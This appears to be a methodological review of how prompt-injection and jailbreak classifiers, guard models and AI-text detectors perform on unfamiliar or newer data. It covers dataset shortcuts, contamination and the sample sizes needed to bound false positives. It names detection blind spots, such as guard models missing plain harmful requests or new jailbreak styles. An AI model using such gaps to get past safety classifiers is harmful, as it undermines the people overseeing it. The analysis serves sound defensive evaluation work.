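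The held-out AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it can fall if their scores are on different scales, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. This probably contributed to the gap, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. However, a company facing prompts from an unfamiliar source would have the same difficulty, because it has to choose a threshold before it sees them.

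The average also hides large differences between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the Llama classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other emails from the same archive, and 17.4% when it didn't. Holding out the SafeGuard dataset lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench, which contains the same general kind of prompt. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool output, the detection rate was 99% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with the smaller Qwen model. A buyer can't use the average to predict how well a classifier will work on their own prompts.

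### When the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in those 11, anything that identifies the source also identifies the label. A classifier that has learned to recognise Enron emails can label them all harmless regardless of any instructions they contain. The other six datasets have both labels, but often in unequal numbers. Based on the dataset sizes, a program that always predicted the more common label for each prompt's source would be right about 90% of the time. Fomin's Llama classifier was right 81.8% of the time on held-out sources, where it could not have learned which label was more common.

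Fomin tested how recognisable the sources are by training a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 89.1% using the raw activations. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest dataset 14%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt. Each number is supposed to represent one recognisable concept, such as role-play or email formatting.

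That a classifier can identify the source doesn't prove that the safety classifier does so. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depends on any single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

Suppose a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of −2.0, so it makes a prompt look harmless. If the weight shrinks to −0.2 when the classifier is trained without the Enron emails, but stays near −2.0 when any other dataset is left out, the feature's retention is 0.1. A feature for "ignore your instructions" whose weight falls from 3.0 to 2.7 at worst has a retention of 0.9. A negative retention means the feature becomes evidence for the opposite label when some dataset is left out.

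Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts with Llama and 22 with Gemma. Some looked convincing, including one that was much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones but kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. For Llama, the count would be 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Low retention also doesn't show that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contained attacks hidden in tool output, a sound feature for recognising them would lose its weight without that dataset.

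Two further results suggest that these shortcuts only partly explain the gap. Disabling all 14 in the Llama classifier changed its average AUC by just 0.001, apparently because other features carry the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The difference between random and held-out testing was also still 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels, where the source alone is much less useful for predicting the label. The classifier may have learned how each dataset's attacks are typically worded, or where the dataset's creators drew the line between harmful and harmless.

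### Fixes that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make the classifiers rely less on the source, including giving small datasets more influence, balancing the types of attack, and training the classifier against a second model trained to predict the source from the classifier's internal representation. The average result on held-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap.

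The most direct of the seven attempts was also the worst. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predict the source and deleted them. Detection of one set of email attacks improved by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent's attacks fell by 34. Deleting 16 random directions had practically no effect. The drop probably occurred because some of the information that identifies the source also helps detect attacks. A hidden instruction in an email is suspicious partly because of where it appears, so a classifier that can't distinguish an email from a question has lost a legitimate clue.

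Holding out one dataset at a time may still make the test too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so leaving out one harmless dataset didn't remove every copy of its prompts from training. Training on similar datasets also makes a held-out one easier to classify. The classifiers caught 71% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when each was left out separately, but only 45% when both were left out together.

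### The home advantage of guard models

Fomin's classifiers are simple, so a fine-tuned guard model might cope better with unfamiliar prompts. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu trained their guard model, LR-Guard, separately on three public datasets and tested each version on all three (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026). The table shows the F1 for unsafe prompts, averaged over three training runs, with each version's results on its own training dataset in bold.

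| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | **88.0%** | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | **88.9%** | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | **83.7%** |

Each column compares the versions on the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between the test sets don't affect the comparison. The home version led by 5.7 to 15.1 points, or 10.5 on average. Results varied by only about a point between training runs. All versions started from Llama-3.1-8B, so its pretraining data can't explain why each version did best on its home test set.

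Comparing scores across a row would be misleading. The version trained on AEGIS scores almost 18 points lower on ToxicChat than on AEGIS, but even the version trained on ToxicChat gets only 83.7% there, which suggests that part of the drop occurs because ToxicChat is harder.

Detailed results from one training run suggest that much of the home advantage comes from disagreement about what counts as unsafe. On ToxicChat, the AEGIS version caught 86.2% of the unsafe prompts, slightly more than the home version's 85.4%, but it wrongly flagged 4.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 1.4% for the home version. Since only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, those extra false alarms account for the whole 13-point difference in F1. The WildGuardMix version also caught more of the unsafe prompts in AEGIS than the home version did, but it flagged 40% of the safe ones, compared with 16%. Other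 losses came from missed unsafe prompts. The ToxicChat version missed 37% of those in WildGuardMix, while the home version missed 13% and had about the same false positive rate.

Labelling standards differ between public datasets. For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba relabelled training data from many public sources under one policy and removed about 10% of it because the labels had flipped between safe and unsafe. The datasets also cover different subjects. According to Sreedhar and colleagues, AEGIS 2.0 concentrates on social and political content, while WildGuardMix extends to areas such as finance and entertainment.

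This home advantage isn't necessarily leakage. If a company labels its own users' prompts under its own policy and trains a guard model on them, it wants the model to learn that policy. The advantage is misleading when a developer presents a score on one dataset's test set as a measure of how well the model recognises harmful prompts in general. It also distorts comparisons between products. Islam and colleagues point out that several competing guard models had trained on data from all three datasets, so all their scores benefit from this advantage.

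### Does a fall on new prompts prove contamination?

A researcher can also write new prompts, which no developer can have trained on. Young (2025) tested ten public guard models this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best performer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data.

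With only 145 new prompts, sampling error is about 8 points, which can't explain a gap of 57. The mix of prompts is a more serious concern, because about 7% of the new prompts were harmless, compared with about 38% of the public ones. A guard model that rarely flags anything would therefore do much better on the public set. But the mix makes little difference for Qwen3Guard, whose overall results imply that it caught roughly 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

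This calculation depends on Young's totals being right, but the paper's counts are inconsistent. The five sources in the main table add up to 1,545 prompts, while the stated total is 1,445, and a later table gives different numbers for two of the sources. These discrepancies are too small to explain the gap, but they make its exact size uncertain.

The strongest rival explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Young wrote them to test how well guard models withstand attack, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles expected to succeed. Such prompts could defeat a guard model that had never seen any of the public datasets. The gap ranged from 6.5 points for one model to 57 for Qwen3Guard, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much each model had memorised. The model with the smallest gap was right on only 56% of the public prompts, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

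Young concedes that the results can't prove contamination. A more informative test would pair each public prompt with a new one of the same type and difficulty, and include a classifier whose developers can show that they trained on neither set. Membership inference is too unreliable to determine whether contamination occurred.

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop for an existing prompt-injection detector, ProtectAI v2. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts the researchers had generated with a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The 50 prompts included prompt injections and jailbreaks, which try to manipulate a chatbot, whereas the harmful half of the 200 are plain requests for harmful content. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI v2 caught all the attempts to extract passwords and 74% of the jailbreaks, but none of the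 plain harmful requests. This difference in prompt type is a simpler explanation for the drop than the memorisation that *GuardNet* infers.

The F1 of 0.000 can't be right as described, either. Neves and colleagues say it is the highest F1 over all possible thresholds, but with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, flagging everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from one fixed threshold, at which the detector flagged almost nothing. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so its scores contained a little information about which prompts were harmful.

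GuardNet, the paper's own detector, had an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.714 on JailbreakBench, where flagging everything would score only slightly lower. The 0.92 is the best result from trying many thresholds on the same 50 prompts. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the F1 on those prompts was 0.77, so the choice of threshold alone could account for most of the difference between the two benchmarks.

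### An unfamiliar source is not a later one

Holding out a dataset doesn't prevent temporal leakage, and neither does holding out one generator when testing AI-text detectors. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, published in 2024, the training data still included email attacks from a dataset published in 2025. If attackers copy one another, the later dataset may contain refinements of the earlier one's methods, which would make the held-out attacks easier to recognise than when they first appeared.

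A held-out-source test can also overstate the effect of time. A company's prompts next month will mostly come from the same users, in the same format, and its staff will label them under the same policy. HarmBench differs from a classifier's training data in all these respects, so a poor result on it is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform on familiar traffic next month.

Separating the two effects requires dated material from at least two sources, labelled by the same people under the same rules. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on posts from forum A written before July, and then measures its detection rate at a fixed false positive rate on four sets of posts that were not used in training. The results (invented here) might be:

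| | Posts from before July | Posts from July |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A | 96% | 91% |
| Forum B | 80% | 74% |

Performance drops 5 points when the classifier is tested on a month of new posts from forum A, the familiar forum, and 16 points when it is tested on posts from forum B from the same period as the original data. The first drop might justify more frequent retraining. The second calls for labelled posts from forum B, and retraining on newer posts from forum A may not reduce it. Jin and colleagues' time splits correspond to the top row, but they concern social media posts and models that predate today's guard models.

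The developer would also need to record when each jailbreak template first appeared, because some of July's posts will use variants of older templates. Reporting a separate detection rate for templates first seen in July would show how well the classifier detects attacks that nobody could have included in its training data. Few new templates may appear in a single month, so the test would have to run for longer than that.

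Finally, the July posts should represent what the classifier will have to screen. Collecting them by keyword could reproduce the cooking-show problem. *HateDay* (2024) avoids this by testing public hate-speech models on a sample designed to represent a whole day on Twitter. Drawing a new sample this way at regular intervals, with the same labelling rules, would turn it into a test of performance over time.

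## Prospective tests: AI-text detectors on writing published after their training

In a prospective test, the tester fixes the classifier first and gathers the texts afterwards. The developer can't have trained on texts that nobody had written yet, so the tester doesn't need to see the training data. For an AI-text detector, the test has five steps:

1. Freeze one version of the detector and record its name and release date.
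2. Write down the threshold, the error rates to report and the rules for leaving texts out, before seeing any scores.
3. Collect human and AI texts from after the release, with both classes from the same weeks.
4. Establish who wrote each text without using a detector.
5. Score every text once and report all the results, including the texts for which the detector gave no answer.

The main difficulty in testing detectors prospectively is establishing who wrote each text. A hospital that runs a sepsis model without showing clinicians its predictions learns within days which patients developed sepsis, but an editor may never learn whether a person or an AI wrote a manuscript. The tester therefore has to establish authorship while collecting the texts, for example by having people write under supervision.

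### Keeping the test material sealed

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a test as leaked from the moment someone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They want the field to rely on competitions, in which many teams face new material at the same time. They worked at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their examples show that sealed tests are workable. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime. In CAFA 5, a 2023 competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers of DAGPap22, by contrast, hid only the labels of texts that already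 existed.

Kaggle can run the submitted models on computers without network access, so the test texts stay private. A company that sells a detector is unlikely to hand over its software, so the tester has to send the texts to the company's server. The texts are then no longer private, and the next version of the detector has to be tested on new ones. This means nobody can repeat exactly the same test on unseen texts. Sculley and colleagues accept this limitation and argue for repeatable procedures instead of fixed test sets.

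Their rule may be stricter than necessary in some fields. They say they were surprised by research showing that image classifiers kept almost the same ranking on new images after years of testing on one public set. But researchers trained those classifiers from scratch on a fixed training set, whereas a detector's developer can add any public text to the training data.

Sealing a test also doesn't protect against faults in how the organisers make it. In a Kaggle competition on finding alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real recordings and matched their averages and spread. But they computed the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision, and the tiny difference was enough to identify them. The line breaks in the arXiv abstracts were a similar mistake.

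### Prompted language models and Pangram on old benchmarks

The most extensive recent comparison of detectors relies mainly on public benchmarks but adds two sets of newer writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) prompted general language models, without web access or examples, to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text's prose, and which came up with its ideas. A text counted as AI if the model put the AI's share at 0.5 or more. Ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The table shows how often the best three and version 4.1 of Pangram's detector judged the prose correctly.

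| | Human ideas and prose (11,689 texts) | AI ideas, human prose (50) | AI ideas and prose (16,149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

Prompting has caught up with fine-tuning since Baidya and colleagues found it much worse. The three models average 98% to 99% across these columns and Pangram averages 98%, though two of the 50 stories in the middle column account for more than a percentage point of Pangram's shortfall. The table omits human texts that a language model had rewritten or polished. Desai and colleagues count all of these as AI prose, while Pangram does so only above a certain amount of editing, so they didn't score Pangram on these texts.

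The false positive rates are based on only 9,687 of the human texts. This subset excludes non-English texts, which might have been machine-translated, and dubious web pages, such as old snippets with AI-written summaries attached. On the remaining texts, Pangram had no false positives, Carbon had one, and Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol had about ten each.

These exclusions are reasonable, but they have a large effect. Carbon misjudged about 35 of the 11,689 human texts, and nearly all of these apparent false flags were among the 2,002 texts that Desai and colleagues left out. Some of those flags may have been correct. Others may show that the model is worse at judging other languages, and the near-zero rates apply only to English. Testers should set such rules in advance because they could otherwise exclude the texts on which a detector fails, even with good intentions. Desai and colleagues also dropped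 454 documents that at least one of the ten models hadn't answered, which a school relying on a single model couldn't do.

### Stories from October 2026

The benchmarks may have been in the language models' training data. To check whether this explained the results, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 newer stories. Fifty were human stories that 20 venues published between 1 and 16 October 2026. People wrote another 50 in their own words, using a language model's ideas. The two tested models wrote the other 100, based on human stories.

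Both models came out in late September, so the published stories are newer than the models and their training cutoffs. This is an advantage because a reported cutoff generally covers only pretraining, and developers may use newer text later in training.

On prose, Opus was 98.7% accurate, 0.5 percentage points lower than on the benchmark fiction, and GPT-6.1 Sol was 96.5% accurate, 1.6 points lower. On ideas, Opus did slightly better than on the benchmark fiction, and GPT-6.1 Sol did 3.4 points worse, the largest drop in the test.

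The true drops may be a little larger, because the 50 stories with AI ideas and human prose seem to be the same 50 as in the benchmark collection, and they make up a quarter of both averages. If accuracy on them didn't change, GPT-6.1 Sol's drop on the other three-quarters was 3.4 × 4/3, or about 4.5 points, for ideas and about 2 points for prose. Even so, this is good evidence that having seen the benchmarks doesn't account for most of these two models' accuracy on fiction. Pangram wasn't part of this test, so the results are no evidence about it.

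With only 50 newly published human stories, the test can't measure a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human stories would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 50. The AI stories also came from just two generators, so the test could easily miss a collapse like the one on Muse-Glimmer.

The labels of the AI stories are certain, but a byline on a 2026 story doesn't prove that a person wrote it. Desai and colleagues collected another 206 stories and novel excerpts from late September and October 2026 to test whether language models could identify who wrote them. Pangram labelled 15 of the 206 as AI.

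Models sometimes recognise a text's author, and a time split doesn't remove this kind of familiarity. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of all 15 texts by writers with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of the texts by writers with no profile there. Recognising a famous novelist's style in a new story would make it easy for a detector to label the story human. This wouldn't help with a student's essay, so a test of detectors for schools needs texts by unknown writers.

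### News from two days in November

The other new set consists of 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. Desai and colleagues couldn't verify who had written them, so they used Pangram's verdicts as the reference. Pangram labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human. Four strong language models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed on 79%.

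A program that labelled every article human would have agreed with Pangram on 81% of them, more often than DeepSeek did. Opus agreed with Pangram on 93% of the articles but missed 23% of those that Pangram had flagged.

Agreement also doesn't show whether Pangram was right. Fable 5.2 agreed with it on 97.6% of the articles, so their accuracies can differ by at most 2.4 points, but both could be near 99% or near 80%. Their errors may well overlap. An earlier version of Pangram's detector missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. If both detectors miss articles by some new generator, those articles count as correctly labelled human text.

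Co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which also supported the research with credits, and this is a reason for caution about using Pangram's verdicts as the standard. The results are not especially favorable to Pangram, though, since GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well on the benchmarks for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

The models flagged many more texts labelled human in the news set than in the benchmarks. Opus's rate rose from 0.1% to 3.4%, and Carbon's from 0.01% to 0.5%. Familiarity with the old human texts could have made the benchmark figures too low. But news articles also differ from the benchmark texts, and Pangram may have missed some AI articles. Opus flagged about 28 articles that Pangram had labelled human. If AI wrote all 28, Pangram caught at most 188 of 216 AI articles, or 87%, which is plausible given its misses on newly released models.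 Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the extra flags may not be errors. The news set therefore can't answer the main question that old benchmarks leave open, which is whether false positives are more common on new writing.

### Years as a clue to authorship

A text that treats 2015 as the present probably has a human author, and a model can use this clue without judging the prose. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. This reasoning fails when someone has a chatbot rewrite an old essay, because the dates stay in. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Opus correctly identified the prose as AI-written 80.3% of the time, but this fell to 35.4% where it cited an early date as evidence.

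To test whether dates decided the verdicts, Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026, except in web addresses and article identifiers. Four models judged both versions. The models also judged the unchanged text twice, because their answers vary from run to run. The table shows how many verdicts changed.

| | Ideas: years changed | Ideas: same text again | Prose: years changed | Prose: same text again |
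|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the three strong models, changing the years made no more difference than repeating the same question. But DeepSeek switched 29 verdicts on ideas from human to AI and one from AI to human, and its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%. It was evidently using early years as a sign of human authorship.

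Opus's poor accuracy when its explanations cited a date is consistent with this result. A model that has already classified a text as human will cite evidence for that verdict, such as an early date. Its explanations would then mention dates more often for the AI-written texts it misjudged, even if the dates had no influence on the verdict. Changing the years is better evidence because it tests that influence directly. The result also shows that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what determines its answer.

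The experiment changed only the numbers, however, so a model could still date an article about the London Olympics from its topic. The three strong models don't depend on written years, but they could use other clues to a text's age as a shortcut. Testing that would require human texts from the same months as the AI texts.

### Two independent tests on older writing

Two groups without ties to the vendors have compared commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas received no vendor funding and declare no conflicts of interest. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 and recorded the version numbers, because vendors can update detectors without notice. Both groups used human writing from before ChatGPT.

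| | Jabarian and Imas | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages | 1,992 | 495, by 99 authors |
| Date of the writing | Before 2020, about half of it from novels published before 2000 | Before 2022 |
| Source | Six public datasets | Blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all free online |
| Could vendors have trained on it? | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged by Pangram | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 0.7% | 0 |
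| Flagged by Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas are for a threshold of 0.5, while Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict. The vendors keep their training data private, so neither test can show whether the detectors were trained on these passages. If they were, the false positive rates are probably too low.

Originality.ai's results show how much the choice of old writing can matter. In Epoch AI's test, it wrongly flagged 16 of 165 fiction passages, or about 10%. In the other test, it flagged only about 2 of 1,992 passages, although 1,000 of them came from novels. Those novels are on Project Gutenberg, a free archive that any developer can download, so the detector may have been trained on them. However, the two tests may also have used different versions of the detector, and modern short fiction is unlike old novels, so leakage is only one possible cause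 of the difference.

The AI passages are less likely to have been in the detectors' training data, since both groups generated them for their tests. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly all the AI passages written from simple prompts, but missed noticeably more when a model imitated a particular author's style.

Jabarian and Imas also report results at the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre of their test set. For Pangram, this threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. Nobody would have chosen those values in advance, so the error rates at these thresholds are best cases. At a threshold of 0.5, which wasn't chosen using the test set, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the generator.

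Pangram had no false positives in either test or on the 9,687 English texts that Desai and colleagues used. These three results are not independent, because Desai and colleagues' collection includes 663 human passages from Jabarian and Imas and 492 from Epoch AI.

### How many human texts a low false positive rate needs

Finding no false positives in a large test is stronger evidence of a low false positive rate than finding none in a small one. If a detector's actual false positive rate is p, its chance of flagging none of n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. The limit is about 1 in 165 for 495 texts, 1 in 660 for 1,992 texts, and 1 in 3,200 for 9,687 texts.

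None of these tests is large enough to support a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. That would take

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

human texts without a single flag, or about 30,000. If the detector flags one text, the tester needs about 47,400, and with two flags about 63,000.

Jabarian and Imas report how much AI text each detector catches when they cap its false positive rate at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. But one false positive among their 1,992 human-written passages is already a rate of 0.05%, so a cap of 0.01% requires the detector to flag none of them, as would a cap of 0.04%.

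A detector can also fail a test of 30,000 texts by bad luck. If its true rate is 1 flag in 20,000 texts, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of flagging none of the 30,000. To give such a detector about an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need to use roughly 200,000 texts and allow some flags.

These numbers hold only if errors are independent, but a detector that misjudges one passage by an author is more likely to misjudge others by the same author. A common correction divides the number of texts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on texts by the same author. Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If ρ were 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), its 495 passages would be equivalent to 165 independent ones.

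Scoring the texts is affordable. At Pangram's standard price, 30,000 documents of the average length in Desai and colleagues' collection would cost about $11,300. Finding 30,000 recent texts that were certainly written by people is much harder. If chatbots had written 1 in 1,000 of them, a detector that catches 95% of AI text would flag 28 or 29 of those 30 texts. These would be counted as false positives, and the detector would fail the test even if it never flagged a human text.

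The alternative is old writing that was never public. Desai and colleagues used such a collection, 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020, to test whether language models could identify the reviewers. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. If a detector flagged none of these reviews, the result would support an upper bound of about 1 in 5,000 on its false positive rate, or a somewhat weaker bound after correcting for several reviews by the same person. Desai and colleagues have since sent the reviews to several model providers, mostly under terms that prohibit training on them, so a cautious tester would look for an archive that nobody has used yet.

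To cover current writing too, a tester could add 1,000 recent texts written by people under supervision. That sample would be far too small to confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but if the rate on current writing had risen to 1%, the detector would flag about ten of the texts.
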